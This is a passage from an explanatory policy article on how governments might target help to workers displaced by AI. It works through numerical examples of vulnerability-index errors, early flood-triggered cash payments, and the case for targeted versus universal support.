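Universal payments avoid missing anyone, including young people who never get a first job, but they are expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, while paying the same to the 6.1 million workers in the vulnerable group would cost $73 billion. The best recent US evidence comes from a trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, in which 1,000 people with low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group,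 which suggests a modest effect on work. The trial could not show how paying the whole country would affect wages, prices and taxes.

### A flag that finds 80 and misses 170

An invented example shows how much an index can contribute. Of 1,000 people who lose their jobs, 250 suffer severe losses. The index flags 160 people, and half of them are among the 250.

| | Severe loss | Milder loss | Total |
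|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 170 | 670 | 840 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

This index is fairly good because 80 of the 160 people it flags are severe cases, compared with 40 in a random group of that size. But it still makes both kinds of targeting error. The other 80 people it flags get help they don't need, and 170 people who need help, more than two thirds of all severe cases, get none.

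Now suppose that help costs $10,000 per person and is useful only to severe cases. Among flagged workers, the programme spends $20,000 for each severe case it reaches. Among the others it would spend

840 × $10,000 ÷ 170 ≈ $49,400

The index changes the decision only when the help is worth between $20,000 and $49,400 to a severe case. If it is worth less, the government shouldn't offer it to anyone, and if it is worth more, everyone who has lost a job should get it.

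Acting before the layoffs is much more expensive. Suppose the 1,000 come from a workforce of 10,000, and the index gives no information about who will lose their job, which is true of the US capacity index. It now flags 1,600 people. Of these, 160 are laid off and 80 suffer severe losses, so the programme spends $16 million and reaches the same 80 people, at $200,000 each. In general,

people helped per severe case reached = 1 ÷ (d × s)

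where d is the chance that a flagged worker loses her job and s is the share of flagged, displaced workers who suffer severe losses. Here it is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 20. To be worth choosing, the early programme would have to help each severe case ten times as much as the same spending after the layoff. If half the workforce were going to lose their jobs, the figure would drop to 4.

By contrast, a cheap measure such as a $5 letter explaining how to claim benefits would cost $8,000 for all 1,600 flagged workers, or $100 for each severe case reached.

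### Paying before the flood

Humanitarian agencies can act early without paying for too many false alarms by agreeing in advance on the forecast threshold that will trigger a payment, how much each household will get and where the money will come from. When the forecast crosses the threshold, they pay without further debate.

In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh triggered payments of about $53 each to roughly 23,000 households, most of which received the money before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared recipients with similar households that had not been paid. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets.

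The rule behind such a scheme is simple. If acting early costs C and avoids harm worth B when the flood arrives, it pays to act when

p > C ÷ B

where p is the forecast probability. A payment of $53 that avoids $150 of harm is worth making once the chance of a flood exceeds about 35%. Vulnerability data have a part in this too, since they can decide which households in the river's path to register beforehand. The forecast decides when to pay.

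A scheme for workers would need a different trigger from the river forecast. US employers with at least 100 staff generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so that notice could trigger benefits, counselling and a training place before the last payday. A sharp fall in local vacancies for an occupation could be an earlier but less certain trigger. Neither trigger requires a prediction about AI, but neither would help people shut out when an employer simply stops hiring, unless the vacancy trigger also offered something to young applicants.

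False alarms can also do more harm when the forecast is of a layoff rather than a flood. A family that gets $53 for a flood that never comes keeps the money, but a clerk who leaves her job to retrain for a layoff that never comes loses months of pay. Early help for workers should therefore be something they can use while keeping their jobs, such as an evening course or advice on claims.

### What an untested index can support

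An index that nobody has compared with later earnings can still be useful where its mistakes are cheap, or where using it reveals them.

| Decision | If the index is wrong | Is an untested index enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Which occupations to survey in more detail | The survey reveals it | Yes |
| Whom to inform about existing help | Some letters go to the wrong people | Yes |
| Which kinds of training capacity to add first | Places stand empty or serve other workers | Yes, together with data on vacancies |
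| How much money to set aside | The fund is too large or too small | No |
| Who qualifies for help | People in need get nothing | No |

The safest early use of the index is to choose which workers to survey, because more data on clerks, for example, would improve the index whatever the results. Expanding training is the most urgent use, because a ministry that waits for layoffs will have more applicants than places. Targeting the wrong occupation is tolerable as long as the new places are open to anyone. A college that expands courses for displaced secretaries can enrol displaced translators instead, provided that employers want the skills it teaches.

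The index is not reliable enough to set budgets, because published versions disagree by a factor of more than two on the number of vulnerable workers. It is also not reliable enough to decide eligibility alone, because a worker wrongly denied help may have no other source of it. A safer approach, similar to California's practice of accepting tracts from more than one version of its index, would be to let workers in listed occupations qualify automatically and let everyone else qualify by showing low savings or a long search for work. The list would then speed up help for some people without denying it to others.

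### Deciding now or waiting for better data

Supporters of early targeting have a strong case. Clerical workers have less to fall back on than most people whom AI could affect, and help that starts only after a redundancy notice may come too late. A government with a limited budget can give 6 million people meaningful help, while the same sum divided among the whole workforce would give each person very little. Starting with one group also lets officials learn what works before job losses become more widespread. Manning and colleagues offer their scores as a starting point for such decisions and acknowledge the scores' limits.

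Supporters of universal help can reply that nobody knows which group to start with, since software developers looked safe to most people a few years ago. Lists also create boundaries that people will fight over, as they have in San Francisco, and programmes for a minority may be easier to abolish. AI Frontiers cites Britain's National Health Service and Finland's free universities as evidence that universal services can last. Universal help would also still work if AI reduced demand across many occupations at once, when the index would be least reliable. Supporters of universal help still have to explain how to fund it, especially once revenue from wage taxes starts to fall.

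AI Frontiers tries to accommodate both sides by introducing policies in phases. In the near term it favours wage insurance, more flexible unemployment benefits and possibly public jobs, along with investment in labour market data and payment systems. Tax reform and support for vulnerable industries follow, and in the long term it discusses public ownership of shares in AI companies and free basic services. This order makes sense if the phases arrive one after another, but AI Frontiers expects them to overlap. It cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If so, the near term could be very short, and the payment systems would have to be in place before the downturn.

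The choice between acting now and waiting to test the index against outcomes depends heavily on when AI could do most office work, and forecasts of that range from a year or two to well over a decade. If a government waits three years for better data, starting when employers have automated a tenth of what they eventually will, then on Levy Yeyati's adoption curves about 13% of the remaining job losses happen during the wait on the slower path and about 66% on the faster one.

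The argument for waiting is therefore weaker if widespread automation is expected soon. That doesn't make the index more accurate, though, and it may make choosing among displaced workers less useful. If jobs became so scarce that 500 of the 1,000 displaced workers suffered severe losses, including 120 of the 160 flagged workers, then 380 of the 840 unflagged workers would be severe cases too. Helping all displaced workers would then be worthwhile once the help was worth about $22,000 to a severe case, instead of $49,400. A slower transition would leave time to test the index on earlier layoffs and would make careful selection more useful.

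Governments can prepare for both forecasts without knowing which is right. They could pass a law now that provides benefits after any layoff and extends them automatically when local vacancies fall below a set level. They could test the index in the meantime. If displacement stayed rare, the law would cost little more than existing unemployment insurance.
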